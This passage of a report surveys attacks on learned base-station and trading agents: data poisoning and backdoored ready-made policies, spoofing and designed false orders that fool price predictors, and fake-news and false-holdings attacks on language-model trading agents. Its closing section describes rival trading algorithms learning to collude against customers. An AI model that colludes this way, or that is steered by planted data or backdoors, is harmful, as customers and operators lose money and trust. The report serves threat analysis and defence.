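If base stations continue to learn after deployment, false measurements can do lasting harm. *When AI has no time to think* (Soldati, Tatino and colleagues at Ericsson, 2026) describes how such learning might work for link adaptation, which decides how much data to pack into each transmission. Too much data causes errors, and too little wastes capacity.

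The base station has about 10 to 30 microseconds for this decision at mid-range frequencies. Large neural networks are too slow, so Soldati and colleagues train a large "teacher" centrally and have smaller "students" imitate it. The students run in the base stations and collect new data for the teacher, and this cycle repeats during training.

In the example, the teacher had about 115,000 adjustable parameters and the smallest student about 3,500. The students closely matched the teacher on three test deployments not used in training. A network the size of the smallest student, trained directly by reinforcement learning, performed 10% to 25% worse. This gives operators a good reason to pool data, even though pooling also spreads the effects of false data.

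A hijacked base station could report successful transmissions as failures. The teacher could then become too cautious and pass this caution on to every student. If the station supplies only 1% of the data, the effect may be small. But if it is one of two stations beside a high-speed railway, it may supply half the data on fast-moving phones, and honest stations elsewhere can't correct its reports. Testing each new student before release would catch a general loss of speed, but it would catch a loss limited to fast-moving phones only if the tests included phones on fast trains.

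The short deadline makes some attacks harder. Zhu and colleagues' attack on a simulated robot hand took about 0.6 seconds to compute each distortion. That would be fast enough to attack an rApp, but tens of thousands of times too slow to respond to each link-adaptation decision. An attacker could still prepare false training data in advance.

When cells share experiences directly, a malicious cell could also invent experiences that look important enough for its neighbours to learn from. *Rogue Cell* lists an earlier attack that intercepted network traffic and poisoned an xApp used to divide capacity among services. The operator may also buy a poisoned model. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) argues that many operators can't afford to train capable xApps themselves and that this has created a growing market for ready-made policies, which may contain backdoors. That market is probably still small, since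 few near-real-time controllers were on offer as recently as 2025.

There appears to be no public evidence of a successful attack on a commercial network that learns while it serves customers. However, the *Open RAN Security Report*, published by the Australian government, lists the poisoning of machine learning as an open challenge.

### Selfish owners and saboteurs

The owner of a cell may break the rules because it benefits from doing so, while a saboteur needs some other reason to do harm. These attackers behave differently in the case of the two cells that take turns. The table gives average speeds in bits per second per hertz, rounded to two decimal places.

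| What happens | A's user | B's user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B take turns | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| A transmits all the time, B keeps to its turns | 2.44 | 0.71 | 3.14 |
| Both transmit all the time | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.83 |
| A wastes its own turns and sends noise during B's | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Selfishness raises A's speed by 41% as long as B follows a fixed policy. If B responds by transmitting all the time too, A ends up 18% worse off than under cooperation. The threat of retaliation can therefore deter an owner from acting selfishly, but only if B can change its behaviour. This is a reason to let base stations keep learning, despite the risk of false data.

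Retaliation doesn't deter the saboteur in the last row, because it has already given up all service to its own user. This attacker, which might be an extortionist or a hostile state, would probably compare a learned attack with simpler options, such as jamming the area or using a malicious application to shut down cells directly. Subtle false measurements would appeal mainly to an attacker who lacks the permissions to shut down cells, or who wants the damage to look like a fault.

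A selfish owner is limited instead by the risk of fines and of losing its sharing agreement, because operators that share equipment have contracts and know one another's identities. Small, deniable lies are therefore more plausible here than the maximally damaging attacks that researchers look for in most experiments on learned teams. A researcher who wants to model a selfish cell should reward it for its own traffic or income, as Blumenkamp and Prorok did with their self-interested agents, and not for the team's losses.

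The two insider threats best supported by evidence are a participant that misreports its measurements and a third-party application with more access than it needs. Both exploit access that open networks are designed to provide, and operators already run such applications on live networks. Jamming is at least as realistic, but operators face it whether or not they use learning. Poisoning becomes more plausible if operators adopt the kind of pooled learning that Ericsson's researchers propose. The evidence is weakest for an adversarial policy hidden in a team of jointly trained base stations, since no operator appears to run such a team.

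## Which threats are realistic in trading?

In trading, a cooperative team can exist only inside one firm, where several agents trade with the same money. Separate firms compete and share no reward.

### Teams inside one firm

A fund that changes its holdings may have many orders to complete in one day. Selling brings in cash and buying uses it up, so an agent that sells too slowly can leave the others unable to buy. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multi-Agent Intention-Aware Communication for Optimal Multi-Order Execution in Finance*, trained a team for this task. Each agent handles one order and decides at every step how much of it to trade. All $n$ agents receive the same reward,

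$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[d_i a_i\left(\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i}-1\right) - \alpha a_i^2 - \sigma z\right].$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of order $i$ that the agent trades at this step, $d_i$ is 1 for a sale and −1 for a purchase, $p_i$ is the current price and $\bar p_i$ is the day's average price. The term with $\alpha$ discourages trades large enough to move the market. The last term penalises the whole team when $z$ is 1, which happens when the cash runs out.

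Before each trade, the agents tell each other what they intend to do and revise their plans over several rounds. The researchers tested the team on historical Chinese and American share prices. In the first American test period, the team's prices beat the day's average by about 8 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with 4 for a learned agent that treated each order separately. The team was out of cash about 1% of the time, versus 14% for the separate agent. The paper describes software that makes such decisions once a minute "in our practice", but does not name any firm that trades with the software.

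Other designs divide the work differently. *Recursive Multi-Agent Trading System* (2026) describes MAPS, in which agents act as independent investors with deliberately different views, and MSPM, which separates forecasts for single assets from decisions about the whole portfolio. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) splits the work of a market maker, a trader that continuously offers to buy and sell, between one agent that sets prices and another that manages risk. Lejmi trained it on data from 417 real prediction markets, but none of the paper's designs made money on average in later tests, and each was trained only once.

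Trading firms say very little about the systems they run, and none appears to have said publicly that it trades with jointly trained agents. They have good reasons to keep their methods secret, so their silence is weak evidence that such teams don't exist. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* describes a platform that uses deep reinforcement learning to execute clients' orders, and *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* reports that it is live for shares. The bank presents it as an algorithm that learns an execution strategy, not as a team. A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes consultation report on AI in capital markets* (2025), a summary of a report by the international body of securities regulators, says that firms increasingly use AI in algorithmic trading, which could mean anything from a simple forecast to a learned team.

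### False orders as false observations

Anyone with a trading account can change what other traders see by placing an order, whereas an attacker who wants to mislead a robotaxi has to build a laser or take over another car. An exchange publishes an order book, which lists the prices people are offering to buy and sell at and the number of shares at each price. A new order appears in the book within moments, and trading agents read it as part of their observations.

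One number that an agent might compute from the book is the size-weighted average price,

$$\frac{\sum_k p_k s_k}{\sum_k s_k},$$

where $s_k$ is the number of shares on offer or in demand at price $p_k$. Suppose the book holds 100 shares for sale at $9.02 and an order to buy 100 at $9.00. The average is $9.01. If an attacker offers another 200 shares at $9.02, the average rises to $9.015, although nobody has traded.

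Spoofing is the practice of placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they fill. A spoofer who wants to sell might place a large buy order just below the best price. Other traders see strong demand and raise their own offers, and the spoofer sells to them and cancels the false order. The danger is that somebody accepts the false order first. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) models this trade-off. In a simplified form, spoofing pays only if

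$$G > qL,$$

where $G$ is the extra income from the genuine order, $q$ the chance that the false order fills, and $L$ the loss from getting rid of the unwanted shares.

For example, a spoofer who sells 1,000 shares for one cent more each than before gains $10. If the false order is for 10,000 shares and unloading them would cost two cents each, the possible loss is $200. Spoofing then pays only if the false order has less than a 5% chance of filling, even without fines.

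Spoofing has been illegal in the United States since 2010, but people still do it. *Nev. Trader To Pay SEC $1.5M To End Spoofing Claims* (Price, 2026) reports that a Las Vegas trader settled claims by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over a four-year scheme that generated more than $1.1 million. The case is evidence that people use spoofing to manipulate what other traders observe in real markets. It doesn't show that any of the trader's victims used learned agents, let alone a team of them.

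### What false orders do to learned models

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) tested whether false orders could fool neural networks. The networks took one minute of size-weighted averages as input and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or barely change ten seconds later. A random guess would be right a third of the time. The attacker had enough capital to place up to $100,000 worth of orders and used the gradient to choose them. The table shows results for one type of network.

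| Share | Correct predictions, no attack | Random orders | Designed orders | Average capital for designed orders (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | 24,055 |
| General Electric | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | 23,853 |
| Nvidia | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | 49,556 |

The random orders used more than $2 million, so the design of the orders mattered far more than their size. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 each at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer were traded. Therefore, the attacker could adjust the average only in coarse steps.

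The attack cost less than $1 on average because few of the orders filled within a minute and prices rose about as often as they fell. This figure leaves out transaction fees and legal risk. The attacker needed the network's weights and the whole minute of market data in advance, which no real trader has.

The researchers removed both advantages in a further test. They used a substitute network to design one fixed sequence of orders intended to push predictions towards a chosen answer at any time. In tests on Ford stock, the sequence changed 40% of the eligible correct predictions made by another type of network, using orders equal to 0.8% of the shares in the book. A real attacker could prepare such a sequence by training a substitute on the market data that exchanges send to everyone. But the simulation added false orders to recorded ones, so other traders never reacted to the false ones.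 The models were also wrong nearly two thirds of the time without an attack, and Goldblum and colleagues did not measure how much money a trader who relied on them would lose.

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) presents a similar attack that works on three prediction models, but its attacker manipulates the data stream that reaches the trader. This would require access to the feed, not just a trading account.

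More recent experiments do measure money, though they use false news and agents built on language models. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a false news item cost the attacker less than a cent to write and led each agent to place $16,000 to $17,000 of orders, nearly all of its $20,000 buying power. The paper estimates that an attacker who traded ahead of these orders could earn $10 per agent, which is only $100 against ten agents but $100,000 against 10,000. The victims' losses were less predictable because they depended on how the market moved next, and some victims could even profit from the trades the attack caused.

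Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, also found that an attack can change an agent's decisions without losing it money. They attacked a team of language-model agents that work as analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager. The attack that changed almost every decision usually had no effect on the value of the portfolio. For instance, an order to sell does nothing if the fund owns none of the shares. A single attempt changed a $100,000 portfolio by less than $100 on average. Sustained attacks did more damage, and one version of the team lost about 12 percentage points of return. Goldblum and colleagues' success rates may therefore be a poor guide to how much a real firm would lose.

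An attack on one order could also disrupt a jointly trained team's other orders. In Fang, Liu and colleagues' design, if the buying agents together want to spend twice the available cash, each can buy only half of what it planned. An outsider who used false orders to delay one large sale could therefore delay every purchase that depended on the proceeds. Nobody appears to have tested this attack.

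### Insiders who can change a model

An insider in a trading team could be an employee, a supplier or a corrupted piece of software. The best-documented case involves an employee of the investment firm Two Sigma. The SEC alleges that he secretly altered at least 14 forecasting models between November 2021 and August 2023, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC criminal actions have not gone away* (2025). He had presented the models' forecasts as unique, but the changes allegedly made them copy the forecasts of the firm's other models. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Quant investment management firm charged securities and wire fraud* that he made the changes after the firm had approved the models, to raise his own pay.

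He has denied responsibility for the losses. In a court filing quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma quant charged with fraud by federal prosecutors* (2025), he blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC has separately said the firm took four years to act on staff warnings about a database of model parameters that many employees could freely access.

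Copied forecasts can do harm even if each looks reasonable. Suppose a firm averages four forecasts with independent errors of about 1% each. The errors partly cancel, and the average is typically wrong by $1\%/\sqrt{4} = 0.5\%$. If three of the forecasts are secretly copies of the fourth, the error stays at 1%, and the firm takes twice the risk it thinks it is taking. A team like MAPS, which relies on differences between its agents, would have the same weakness. The models in the Two Sigma case weren't jointly trained agents, but an attacker would need the same access to tamper with such agents.

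A supplier could plant a backdoor before delivery, and an accomplice could then trigger it from outside by placing a particular pattern of orders. An attacker who corrupts a component needs no access to the model. *TradeTrap* (2025) gave language-model agents false reports of their own holdings while the real accounts stayed correct. One agent kept buying the same asset, another kept selling, and one test ended in a 61% loss.

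The damage also depends on which agent the attacker controls. When Na and colleagues compromised the risk manager, which made the final decision, the honest agents' earlier work no longer mattered. Letting three analysts vote helped only when the two honest ones agreed, because otherwise the false vote could complete a majority.

### Limits, kill switches and surveillance

Trading has stricter automatic controls than most settings where researchers study learned teams. In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. In the European Union, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send (Article 15). They must also have a kill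 function that cancels all their open orders at once (Article 12), monitor their trading in real time (Article 16) and run automated surveillance for market manipulation (Article 13).

These controls work the same way whether an order comes from a person, a learned agent or an intruder. A hijacked agent that tries to sell a hundred times its normal amount should hit a limit. Knight Capital lacked adequate limits in 2012, when its faulty software sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 for customers. Nobody had attacked the firm, but it lost over $460 million in less than an hour.

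An insider who stays within the limits can do slower damage. Suppose a team of agents trades $10 million a day and a compromised agent worsens the team's average price by 4 basis points, for example by selling slightly late. The firm loses $4,000 a day, or $1 million over 250 trading days, and an accomplice who knows about the delays could trade against the team. A loss of this size would also cancel the advantage that Fang, Liu and colleagues' cooperating agents had over separate agents in the American test.

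No single order would reveal the problem, because bad prices are common. Even that team beat the average price on only about 55% of its American orders. If prices on individual orders typically vary by 100 basis points, the firm would need about 2,500 independent orders for a shift of 4 basis points to equal two standard errors. Surveillance for manipulation wouldn't help, because it is designed to detect orders that mislead the market, and this agent's orders are genuine.

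Surveillance is more useful against spoofers. Schroeder de Witt describes a 2020 study in which a spoofing strategy became less effective as it adapted to evade improving detectors. Kazari and colleagues' detector had a similar effect on insiders in StarCraft. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) compares combinations of order-level controls on simulated traders, but it has no independent record of which real orders were manipulative.

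A firm could guard against model tampering by storing a digital fingerprint of the approved parameters and refusing to run any model that doesn't match it. This would stop the kind of change alleged at Two Sigma, provided that the same employee couldn't replace the fingerprint. Regulators are starting to look at more than the orders a model places. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes non-binding guidance for supervisors that covers the full lifecycle of AI systems.

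The most realistic threat to a team of trading agents is an employee or supplier who tampers with model parameters, because some of these people already have access and small changes can pay well. Spoofing is just as real, but it worked on human traders and simple programs long before anyone trained neural networks to trade.

### When rival algorithms cooperate

Collusion between rival firms' algorithms is a different problem, in which agents that should compete learn to cooperate at their customers' expense. An attack on a team makes cooperation fail, and the team's owner bears the loss.

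Suppose two market makers each earn the gap between their buying and selling prices. If both set a gap of 3 cents, they split the trade and each earns 1.5 cents per share traded in the market. If one cuts its gap to 2 cents, it wins all the trade and earns 2 cents for one round. The other then responds, both fall to a gap of 1 cent, and each earns 0.5 from then on. With a discount factor $\delta$, keeping the gap wide pays at least as well as undercutting if

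$$\frac{1.5}{1-\delta} \ge 2 + \frac{0.5\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds whenever $\delta$ is at least 1/3. Two agents that care enough about future rewards can therefore keep prices bad for customers without exchanging a message or sharing a reward.

Neither agent in this example is compromised. Each follows its own policy on sound inputs and earns more for its owner, so a detector that looks for a member harming its team would find nothing. Defences that make cooperation more robust wouldn't help the customers either, because customers benefit when the agents stop cooperating.
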